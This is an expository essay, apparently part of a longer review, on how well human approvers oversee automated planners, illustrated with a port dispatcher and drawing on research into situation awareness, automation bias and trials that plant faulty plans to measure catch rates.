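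There are reasons to discount this prediction. Remembering a word is very different from understanding a yard full of trucks, and the effect has limits even for words. In *Generation effect*, Matuschak quotes the psychologists Karpicke and Zaromb, who point out that when people must recall a whole list without prompts, those who generated it often do no better than those who read it, and sometimes do worse. Generating the items seems to interfere with memory for their order, which matters here because a truck schedule is largely a matter of order.

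Readers do not always process information poorly, either. In *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, people first experienced how much better they remembered what they had generated. They then remembered more of what they read, and the advantage of generating disappeared on later tests.

Making the plan herself would not give the dispatcher a missing fact either. If she drafted the 10:02 schedule from the planner's map, she would probably also send trucks 4 and 9 down lane 7, and she would remember doing so. Drafting helps her catch this kind of error only if it makes her consult something other than the map.

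### Losing the signs of trouble

People who control something by hand learn from how it responds. Willems and Heiney note that automated systems often change or remove this feedback, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the loss, so the pilot was unaware of it until the autopilot could no longer do so. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

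When the dispatcher routed trucks by hand, she expected truck 4 at the crane at a certain time, and if it wasn't there, she knew something was wrong. Now the planner's reassignments hide that sign. She also learns little from rejecting a schedule, because the trucks never follow it and she can't see whether it would have failed. After 240 decisions she may know almost nothing about how good her judgement is and have no reason to think she should check more.

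Feedback can also be present but hard to interpret. Barshi (2024), writing in an aviation safety magazine, describes automation whose workings are mostly hidden from dispatchers, which puts them out of the loop. Airlines train pilots extensively in which states their automation can be in and how it moves between them. Without similar training, the port's dispatcher might see truck 4's jobs move to truck 6 and assume this is routine optimisation, when the change is the only visible sign of a closed lane.

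A new display can also draw attention away from an old one. Willems and Heiney tracked the controllers' eyes and found that, as automation increased, data controllers looked less at the radar and more at the decision-support tool's screen. They looked at the radar more when traffic was heavier. Similarly, a dispatcher who spends most of her time on the schedule screen can miss information that the planner lacks, because that screen can't show it.

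It is hard to say how much of the out-of-the-loop problem comes from poor feedback alone. The 747's crew might have missed a clearer sign too, and the controllers' new tool changed their work as well as their displays. But unlike complacency, poor feedback can cause even a dispatcher who is suspicious of every schedule and has time to check it to miss a bad one.

### The case that approving frees attention

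Routing 12 trucks by hand would leave the dispatcher little time for anything else. If she only approves schedules, she can watch the cameras and listen to the radio, which is how she would find out about a closed lane. She might therefore understand the yard better than if she routed the trucks herself.

A second experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report supports the first step of this argument. Another 24 young adults worked on the joystick, gauge and fuel tasks, and the experimenters automated one task at a time for ten minutes. People did better with the joystick and responded faster to the gauges when another task was automated, though the benefit for the gauges faded with practice. The experimenters found no sustained loss of performance when people took back the automated task.

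But people gave the freed attention to their other tasks. The experimenters had built small errors into the automation, such as a target that slowly drifted, and asked people to report any they noticed. People reported 50% of the errors when the joystick task was automated, 40% when the gauges were and 25% when the fuel task was. These figures are rough because people had to remember the errors until the end of a block. The results suggest that a dispatcher who no longer drafts schedules will do her other work better, but that work may not include finding out what is happening in the yard.

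The experiment in which thirty students cleared coloured boxes from a screen gives more direct evidence. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber found that awareness was better and workload lower at some of the higher levels of automation. This seems to contradict what Endsley and Kiris had found four years earlier, but workload may explain the difference. Endsley and Kaber designed the box task so that nobody could clear every box, and students who got help had more attention to spare for the rest of the screen. Someone whose task is already easy gains much less from help and still becomes less involved. The box task also had everything worth knowing on one screen, whereas the port's dispatcher has to look beyond the planner's display.

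In Willems and Heiney's study, by contrast, the air traffic controllers' workload generally rose as automation increased, and their awareness fell. They used paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts between aircraft, or a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. They were new to the tool, so some of the extra workload might have disappeared with experience. By some measures, however, awareness was lowest with the electronic strips. Expert observers nevertheless rated the controllers' performance as better with more automation, wherever they saw a difference. A port that judged its dispatcher by how smoothly the trucks ran could likewise miss a loss of awareness.

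Monitoring also uses some of the attention that automation frees. Studies reviewed by Willems and Heiney found that sustained monitoring is tiring and that people rate it as hard work, even when little is happening. Their remaining attention may drift to thoughts unrelated to the task, which is called mind wandering. A dispatcher can look at the lane 7 camera while planning her weekend, and neither the camera log nor an eye tracker would show it. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, lists attention allocation and engagement as separate parts of overseeing automation. Someone can have plenty of attention to spare and still not be engaged with the task.

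## Finding out what the approver knows

To find out what the dispatcher has understood, the port has to ask her the right questions. If asked whether she knows what is going on in the yard, she may truthfully say she thinks so, even if she doesn't know that lane 7 is closed. A quiz on every detail of the yard would penalize her for ignoring things she doesn't need to know. Researchers therefore start with the decisions a person has to make and work out which facts those decisions require.

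### From decisions to questions

The usual method is goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced people about their goals, lists the decisions that each goal involves, and writes down what a person must perceive, understand and foresee to make each one. For the port, the steps might run like this:

1. **Goal:** keep the cranes supplied without stranding any trucks.
2. **Decision:** should the trucks follow this schedule?
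3. **What the decision turns on:** whether every truck can drive its route, whether each crane will get its next container in time, and whether the schedule already running is any better.
4. **What she must know:** to judge the routes, for example, she must know which lanes are closed, which trucks are due to use them, and when the first truck will reach a barrier.

The last part of step 3 is easy to miss, but it matters because the schedule that stays in force after a rejection may also use lane 7. The analyst should also add the decision the approver faces whenever the planner is off, which is where to send each truck next. That decision depends on the trucks' positions and loads.

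Endsley's list of this kind for pilots includes fuel and the time and distance available on that fuel. The list records what a pilot needs rather than what the equipment provides, so it includes terrain even though the navigation display at Cali showed none. Endsley says that this display supported local awareness, which serves a single goal such as following a flight path, but not global awareness, which lets a person see that another goal has become more urgent. An analyst who drew the questions for the dispatcher from the planner's screen would test only local awareness. The dispatcher could answer every question about the routes correctly and still not know about the barrier.

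*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, notes that the guidance on deriving questions is largely conceptual and that choosing them takes subjective judgement. If nobody the port interviews has dealt with a closed lane, the list may leave out lanes.

### Asking during the work

The best-known way to test what a person knows about the situation is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the person what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter can then score the answers as right or wrong against the simulator's record.

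*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) recommends SAGAT as current best practice and describes the procedure. People get three to five practice runs. The first freeze comes no earlier than three minutes into a run, and later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze lasts at most two minutes and includes about 10 to 15 questions. At the port, this would mean a freeze every two or three schedules.

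SAGAT can mislead because its questions can change what a dispatcher pays attention to. If the experimenter keeps asking about closed lanes, she will start looking for them. Asking a wide range of questions makes this less likely but does not rule it out. She must also answer from memory because the displays are blanked, so someone who remembers little but knows exactly where to look may score low. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis offers some reassurance, as it found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. SAGAT also requires freezing the task, so it can't be used in a working port.

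Real-time probes avoid the freeze. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on while the experimenter asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A person who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond sooner. The experimenter can also disguise a probe as part of the job, such as a radio call from a crane foreman asking when truck 4 will arrive.

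But a slow answer may only mean that the dispatcher is busy, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. SPAM also lets people put off a question until a quieter moment, so the answers may over-represent the times when they understood the situation well. A probe can also draw attention to the fact it is meant to test, because if the foreman asks whether lane 7 is open, the dispatcher will check.

According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley's meta-analysis found that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, compared with 64% for SPAM. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT's freezes worsened performance or workload, while 6 of 15 found that SPAM did. However, Endsley developed SAGAT, and her way of counting favours positive results, as her critics showed when they re-examined the link with performance.

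#### Ratings and behaviour

It is much easier to ask people to rate their own awareness after the session, as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique does. But most studies find no significant correlation between these ratings and the answers to probes. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people tend to rate themselves higher after a session that went well. This is a serious flaw when rating an approver, because the planner's reassignments hide the trouble, and a dispatcher who missed the barrier may think she had an excellent shift. Her confidence is still worth recording next to each probe answer, because a dispatcher who is wrong and sure of herself has no reason to check a camera.

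Trained observers can rate a person's awareness from what they do and say. In medical teams, observers have tended to agree less about awareness than about other skills, perhaps because it is harder to see. They would have even less to observe in someone whose only visible act is to press "accept".

Eye tracking shows where a person looks, so it is mainly evidence about perception. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, and four of them found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Brain recordings might reveal more. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded electrical activity in the brain and changes in its blood oxygen, partly while people monitored automation, to see whether such measures could replace SAGAT's freezes. But a measure that works for one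 person may not work for others. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* describes models that predicted 31 people's probe scores from their physiology and behaviour, with larger errors for people whose data the models had not been trained on.

Inferring awareness from results is the least reliable method. A dispatcher may reject the 10:02 schedule because she dislikes how it looks, without knowing about the barrier, or accept 237 good schedules without reading them. Testing her with deliberately bad plans shows whether she stops them, but not what she knew when she stopped them.

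### Six questions for the dispatcher

Suppose the port builds a simulated yard and tests two people with the same traffic and radio messages. One approves the planner's schedules, and the other draws up schedules by hand. The experimenter freezes the simulation 12 times for each person and asks six questions, fewer than the recommended number to keep the example short. The scores below are invented.

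| Level | Question | Approver, correct out of 12 | Schedule-maker, correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which lanes are closed? | 10 | 10 |
| Perception | Which trucks are carrying a container? | 9 | 10 |
| Comprehension | Which trucks cannot finish their current route? | 5 | 9 |
| Comprehension | Which trucks are running late? | 6 | 10 |
| Projection | Which crane will run out of work first? | 4 | 8 |
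| Projection | Where will truck 4 be in four minutes? | 5 | 7 |

The approver and the schedule-maker score almost the same on perception, at 19 and 20 out of 24, but the approver scores much lower on comprehension (11 against 19) and projection (9 against 15). In total, the approver gets 39 out of 72 (54%) and the schedule-maker 54 (75%). These totals hide where the gap is, which illustrates why *Measuring Situation Awareness* advises against combining scores across levels. More cameras would do little for this approver, because she usually knows which lanes are closed but fails to connect the closures with the routes. If she had scored 2 on the first question, the port would have to find out why the news was not reaching her.

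The scorer must check the answers against the simulated yard, not the planner's map. "No lanes are closed" would count as correct at 10:02 if it were checked against the map. The scenarios also need enough closures and delays, since a person who always answered "none" to the third question would do very well on an ordinary day.

Two people are too few to show that the role made the difference. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* found that differences between individuals accounted for much of the variance in awareness scores, so the schedule-maker might have scored higher in either role. The port could have several dispatchers do both jobs, with half starting in one and half in the other, and compare each dispatcher's scores across the two.

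### How well the scores predict performance

Managers at a port that improves these scores will want to know whether the work has improved too. Researchers usually express the link between the scores and performance as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the two have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together exactly along a straight line.

Endsley's meta-analysis reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that these averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. They re-examined 38 of her 46 papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of them not significant. With all 241 included, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

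The filter has a large effect because the studies were small, with a median of 24 people. With 24 people, a positive correlation must be at least about 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test, so averaging only the significant results gives a high figure even if the true link is weak. Endsley also scored each paper on whether awareness predicted performance, and gave full marks for a single significant result, no matter how many other results were not significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding a significant result with one test, but a 79% chance of finding at least one with three. They pointed out that her figures for how well SAGAT and SPAM detect differences come from the same kind of counting, so the 94% is probably too high as well.

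Even 0.29 may be an overestimate, since 14 of the papers mentioned another 139 results in too little detail to include. In a broader search, Bakdash et al. (2021) collected 678 correlations from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, calls the link moderate, which may be consistent with these averages because researchers often call correlations of about 0.3 moderate.

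A correlation of 0.26 means that awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow bell curves and the port picks two dispatchers at random, the one with the higher awareness score will also be the better performer about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The 0.26 is an average, and Bakdash gives a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual results, so in some settings people with higher scores may do no better, or even slightly worse.

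Endsley used the filter because, as she rightly noted, not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Knowing which trucks are loaded does not help the dispatcher spot a closed lane, and including such results in an average will weaken the measured link between awareness and performance. But she treated a result as relevant if it was significant, which assumes what the analysis was meant to test. The port can instead use its task analysis to decide in advance which questions are relevant. For instance, it might predict that the first and third questions will be related to catching schedules that use closed lanes and that the second will not. It could then report all three results, whatever they are.

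Until someone has done that, a higher awareness score is weak evidence that an approver will stop more bad plans. The score is mainly useful for diagnosis. If a dispatcher misses a bad schedule, her answers can help show whether she lacked a fact or failed to see what it meant.

### Is "lost situation awareness" an explanation?

In the incident report, the port's investigators might write that the dispatcher accepted the 10:02 schedule because she had lost situation awareness. If their only evidence is that she would otherwise have rejected it, their reasoning is circular, because they infer the loss from the same decision they use it to explain.

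In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader case against explanations of this type, which they called folk models. Their main example was complacency. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed that the field pay less attention to states of mind, which researchers can only infer, and more to the characteristics of performance.

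Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also rejected the claim that nothing could refute it.

The reply works for probes because a dispatcher's answers at a freeze are right or wrong before anyone knows how the schedule will turn out, so they can't simply restate the outcome. The modest correlations also support the reply, because a concept that was just another name for good performance would correlate with it far more strongly. But a claim that evidence could refute in principle also needs a fair test. Bakdash and colleagues argue that a theory is unfalsifiable if researchers can test it only by selecting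 the results that support it.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is much stronger against accident reports, because nobody asked the operators what they knew at the time. Endsley reports that, in a review covering 1989 to 1992, problems with situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the airline accidents associated with human error. Accident reviewers know how each flight ended, and they can easily find something that the crew did not know. Flight recordings can supply independent evidence, such as a pilot asking where the aircraft is. Without such evidence, the figure may show little more than that the crews made mistakes.

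Dekker later warned that investigators can use the concept of situation awareness to blame people for "losing" it. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to him, keeps the concept but argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. At the port, the repair crew knew about the closure, but there was no reliable way for the news to reach the planner's map or the dispatcher. If investigators test only the dispatcher, they will find a gap in her knowledge and may stop there. They should also record who else knew and how the news was supposed to reach her.

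## Testing whether the approver catches a bad plan

A dispatcher can answer every question about the yard correctly and still accept the bad 10:02 schedule a minute later. To measure how often she catches bad schedules, the port has to give her some and count how many she rejects. The result depends on which faults the schedules contain, because people detect some more readily than others.

### What can be wrong with a plan

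The port should test for three faults separately:

- **Goal fault:** the plan serves the wrong goal. The schedule keeps crane 3 busy, say, although the ship at crane 1 has to sail first.
- **Implementation fault:** the plan serves the right goal in the wrong way. The 10:02 schedule sends trucks 4 and 9 to the right crane, but down a closed lane.
- **Cumulative fault:** each plan in a run is acceptable, but together they do harm. Each schedule might put off the same container by 2 minutes because another job is slightly more urgent. After 30 schedules, the container is an hour late.

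An ordinary catch rate leaves out cumulative faults. A scorer who judged those 30 schedules one at a time would class them all as good and credit the dispatcher with 30 correct acceptances.

### Pilots who could refuse

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots detect goal and implementation faults, which they call conflicts. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, known as clearances. The automation proposed goals and actions, which the pilots could refuse. Each descent contained a different conflict. The definitions below come from Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), and the port examples are invented.

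| Conflict | Definition | Example in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction clashes with other constraints or rules | A schedule stores chemicals where yard rules forbid them |
| Impossible goal | The instruction does not fit the current state, such as an order to "descend" to a higher altitude | A schedule sends a truck for a container that has already left |
| Implementation: less than expected | The automation does only part of the job | A schedule reroutes truck 4 around a closure but not truck 9 |
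| Implementation: more than expected | The automation does something extra | A schedule clears the queue at crane 3 but also takes a truck away from crane 1 |
| Implementation: unexpected method | The automation does the job in an unexpected or undesirable way | A schedule supplies the right crane through a closed lane |

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead. They did worse under time pressure, and particularly badly with implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

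Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes automation doing more than the pilot expected. When a pilot selects a different runway, the flight management computer deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, however, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check that the system did what they asked and have no reason to look for other changes. The port's dispatcher might likewise check that a schedule clears the queue at crane 3 and never look at crane 1. A test that planted only closed lanes would not reveal this weakness.

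Some pilots also failed to notice impossible goals. In Olson's account of the simulator study, pilots using a system that automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice that a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, they intervened late or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

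Olson and Sarter also compared text and graphical displays. They attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. The summary of Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), lists time pressure and trust among the factors that contributed to poor detection, but not the choice between text and graphics.

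Pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as one would expect, but surprisingly, so did pilots with low trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less and so know less about how it behaves. A port therefore can't assume that a suspicious dispatcher is a good checker. Detection also didn't improve steadily with experience. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. A port that tests only newcomers and veterans could miss a similar dip.

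### Faults that build up

No experiment seems to have tested whether approvers notice a run of plans that are acceptable singly but bad together. The flight-planning research described below includes one related case, but it involves a single pilot who was making a plan rather than approving one. He drew a route around some storms one leg at a time, each time choosing the leg that looked better locally. He ended up with a route between two severe thunderstorms and never compared it with the alternative on the other side.

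*Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) is a theoretical comparison of two rules for consenting to a plan, both based on whether the people affected can interpret it. They judge each step by itself under memoryless consent, and the sum of the steps so far under audited consent. The paper proves that neither rule is always stricter than the other. Steps that are interpretable one at a time can add up to an uninterpretable position, which only audited consent blocks. A step that people cannot interpret scores 0 by itself, but if it brings the total to 1 unit they can interpret and 0.3 units they cannot, that total scores about 0.917, so audited consent allows the step and memoryless consent blocks it.

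The port's dispatcher gives memoryless consent if she judges each schedule only by itself. If she reviewed an hourly summary instead, she would probably see the late container, but she might miss two trucks stuck at a barrier among an hour of successful deliveries. A plan would therefore have to pass both checks. Letting a plan switch between the two rules from step to step would give the port less protection because, as the paper proves, it allows some plans that neither rule would allow by itself.

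To test for cumulative faults, the port has to count runs of schedules instead of single schedules. It could plant an hour in which every schedule puts off the same container, and record whether the dispatcher objects and how late the container is by then. But 29 such runs would take 29 hours, or more than three and a half shifts.

### The poor route through the storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, replanned flights. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning aid to solve the same four problems. In the third problem, thunderstorms blocked the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and the computer first suggested passing to the east, between two large, severe storms. This was a poor route because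 the storms could easily have grown and merged, a risk the computer left out because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

| Version of the aid | What the computer did | Pilots who chose the poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | Calculated fuel, times and altitudes for routes the pilot drew | 1 of 10 |
| Sketching and search | Also found a route on request, within the pilot's limits for turbulence and rain | 3 of 10 |
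| Automatic suggestion | Also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem | 4 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The actual numbers were four pilots and one. If the design made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

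The first problem gives stronger evidence that suggestions change what people choose. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, while only two of the ten who sketched their own route chose it. Most of the other eight stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable, so the pilots who followed the computer made no error, but the suggestion changed how closely they examined the route. Pilots who drew a route leg by leg had to zoom in on the map, where they could see that one leg passed close to the forecast storm. They then asked themselves what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country and concluded that it was fine.

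Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In the storm problem, nine of the ten pilots who got automatic suggestions worked out at least two quite different routes in detail, compared with five of those who only sketched routes. Several of the pilots with suggestions considered the better, western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and then chose the computer's route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. A port that checked only whether its dispatcher had opened other screens would rate a dispatcher who behaved like these pilots as careful.

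Pilots can choose less efficient routes when the computer doesn't suggest one. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who sketched chose a route into headwinds that used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Only one of the other twenty failed to take the better northern side. In the storm problem, one pilot who sketched went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than on the western route. Sketching would do better than the computer's suggestions on a test that counted only dangerous plans, but worse on one that counted only fuel.

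The pilots could also draw an alternative route and compare the two, whereas the dispatcher can only accept or reject a schedule. Some pilots still chose the poor route. The dispatcher's task is easier than theirs if she only needs to spot a fault, but harder if she can't tell whether a schedule is poor without seeing a better one.

#### Later experiments

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the identical experiment the researchers ran with 27 airline dispatchers. Drawing on both groups, Smith et al. (1997) concluded in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that a suggestion shown early, while people are still working out the problem, can influence how they assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

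In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder looked for the same effect in military planning. Eighteen members of the US armed forces listed what an enemy might do in three scenarios, with or without a program's help. In one scenario, the program left out every option in which the enemy covered all possible approaches. Five people, three of them experts, made the same omission with the program's help, compared with one working by hand. Even so, independent evaluators did not rate the lists made with the program significantly worse than those made by hand.

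Four of the five had drafted their own list before seeing the program's, so drafting first did not reliably protect people. But two of the study's three procedures had people draft first, so we would expect most of the five to have done so even if the order made no difference. The type of error may also matter. It is harder to notice that a list lacks an option than that a route passes between two storms, and Hayes and colleagues think a single risky solution may be the more dangerous error.

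### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation from the machine.

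If the dispatcher sends trucks down lane 7 because the schedule recommends it, she makes a commission error. Suppose the port added a light that warned of closed lanes but relied on the same out-of-date map. The light would stay off at 10:02, and if she took that to mean the lanes were open, she would make an omission error. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* describes Meyer's related distinction between compliance, responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, assuming all is well when it is silent. The distinction matters when a designer sets the alarm's threshold, because a more sensitive alarm misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. If the port installs such a light, it has to plant some schedules for which the light wrongly stays off and others for which it wrongly comes on.

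In Olson's simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a particular page of the flight computer failed to detect an error that the page would have revealed. Olson blames the page's layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers, so automation bias may not be the main cause. Any pilots who didn't open the page lacked the information they needed to detect the error and aren't counted in this figure, so the overall miss rate may well have been higher.

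Radiologists have made commission errors at much higher rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

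| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The fall in accuracy includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave, so it overstates the harm done by the wrong ones. But even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment is close to an approval test because a person with access to the evidence receives a machine's conclusion and may overrule it. The port's dispatcher has one disadvantage by comparison, because the radiologists could see the mammogram but her screen doesn't show the barrier.

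Lack of time or attention doesn't seem to explain all of this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested people who prescribed medicines with help from a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice. Neither interruptions nor more complex scenarios significantly increased omission or commission errors. When the advice was wrong, people who were interrupted made 9.7% fewer commission errors, though this could be chance. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, by contrast, complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks. Giving a port's dispatcher a quiet room may therefore lead her to check the cameras more often without making her less likely to follow a bad schedule.

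Adding a second approver may not help either. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight-simulation experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. According to Olson, second crew members catch few errors because both members have a similar awareness of the situation and the automation. Two port dispatchers looking at the planner's map would have the same problem.

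### How many rejections are right

A catch rate means little without the rate at which the approver rejects good plans. A dispatcher who rejected everything would catch every bad schedule and bring the port to a halt. Suppose that tests show she catches 60% of bad schedules and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. In an average shift, her decisions would look like this:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
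|---|---|---|---|
| Bad schedules | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Good schedules | 11.9 | 225.1 | 237 |
| Total | 13.7 | 226.3 | 240 |

Only 13% of her rejections are justified, because good schedules so outnumber bad ones that even a small error rate produces many wrong rejections. If she caught all three bad schedules and still rejected 5% of the good ones, the figure would rise only to 20%. She could wrongly reject no more than 0.76% of the good schedules for half of her rejections to be justified if she caught 60% of the bad ones.

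About seven in eight of her rejections are unnecessary, but a manager who pressed her to reject fewer could be making a mistake. She makes about 6.6 wrong rejections for every right one, so her rejections are better than accepting everything if following a bad schedule does more than 6.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A wrong rejection leaves the trucks on the previous schedule for another 2 minutes. A bad schedule that strands two trucks and idles a crane for half an hour probably does far more than 6.6 times as much harm.

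Experiments also need to measure how often people reject good advice as well as bad. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study, people chose a manoeuvre with advice from an automated aid. They followed the aid 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they rejected about 43% of the bad advice and about 25% of the good. The difference was statistically significant, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. At the port, however, the same rates would mean about 1.3 right rejections and 58.5 wrong ones in a shift, so only about 2% of rejections would be justified.

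### Running a trial

Waiting for real errors is a poor way to measure the catch rate. They are rare, and the port may never learn about those the dispatcher accepted. A simulated yard lets the experimenters plant bad schedules and know exactly which ones they are. A trial could run as follows:

1. **List the faults.** Draw them from incident records and from the task analysis, and include goal, implementation and cumulative faults.
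2. **Decide how she could find out.** For each fault, write down which source reveals it, such as a radio call or a camera. If no source does, a miss shows that the port failed to inform her, not that she failed to check.
3. **Let the planner make the mistake.** Leave the closed lane open in its map and let it compute the schedule. An experimenter who drew the bad schedule by hand might make it look different from the rest.
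4. **Keep the rest of the job.** Schedules should arrive every 2 minutes, and the dispatcher should have her usual calls to answer.
5. **Record every decision.** This includes rejections of good schedules and the time each decision took.
6. **Ask for reasons afterwards.** Replay the rejected schedules at the end and ask what was wrong with them. If she had to explain every rejection at the time, accepting would become the easier choice.

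Her reasons for rejecting a bad schedule show whether she noticed the fault or was lucky. If she wrongly rejects 5% of good schedules, she would reject about one bad schedule in 20 even if she never noticed a fault. The trial should also include some dispatchers who write schedules for the same traffic themselves, as the flight-planning experiment did. Without that comparison, the port won't know whether its dispatchers miss a fault because they only approve schedules or because anyone would miss it.

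Experimenters' expectations are a poor guide to where problems will appear. Layton and colleagues designed the storm problem as a trap, but they did not predict that pilots who were given suggestions would think less about the uncertain forecast in the first problem. They remarked that they, like the pilots, had overlooked this uncertainty.

#### How many bad plans to plant

To show with 95% confidence that the dispatcher catches more than 90% of bad schedules, the port needs to plant 29 of them, and she must catch them all. If her true catch rate were only 90%, the chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28, the chance would be 5.2%, just over the 5% limit.

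| Misses allowed | Planted schedules needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The port has to choose a row before the trial. Planting 17 more schedules whenever a dispatcher missed one of the first 29 would give her a second chance to pass and reduce the confidence to below 95%.

A good dispatcher can fail the test. Someone whose true catch rate is 95% has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29 bad schedules, and even someone whose rate is 99% will fail about one time in four. If the port wants to estimate a dispatcher's catch rate rather than set a pass mark, it should report a range. If she catches 18 of 30, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%.

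The calculation also assumes that each planted schedule is an independent test of the same ability. If all 29 schedules had a closed lane as their fault, a perfect score would show only that she notices closed lanes, and by the tenth she would be looking for them. If five dispatchers share the 29, a perfect score gives some evidence about the group's average but little about any one dispatcher.

### How planting changes behaviour

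At the port's real rate of 1 bad schedule in 80, a trial would need 2,320 schedules, or nearly ten shifts, to include 29 bad ones. At 1 in 8 it would need 232, which fits into one shift. But someone who meets a bad schedule every 16 minutes has good reason to look for the next, so the shorter trial probably gives too high a catch rate. The evidence for this is mixed. In the gauge-monitoring experiment, people who had more faults to catch did not catch a larger share of them. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists still followed many of the wrong ones.

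Knowing about the test can also change how people work. *Check the box!* reports that in flight simulations, people held responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. People told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system also did better. A dispatcher in a trial knows someone is scoring her decisions and can usually guess what the trial is about, so the port should treat her score as the best it can expect on an ordinary day.

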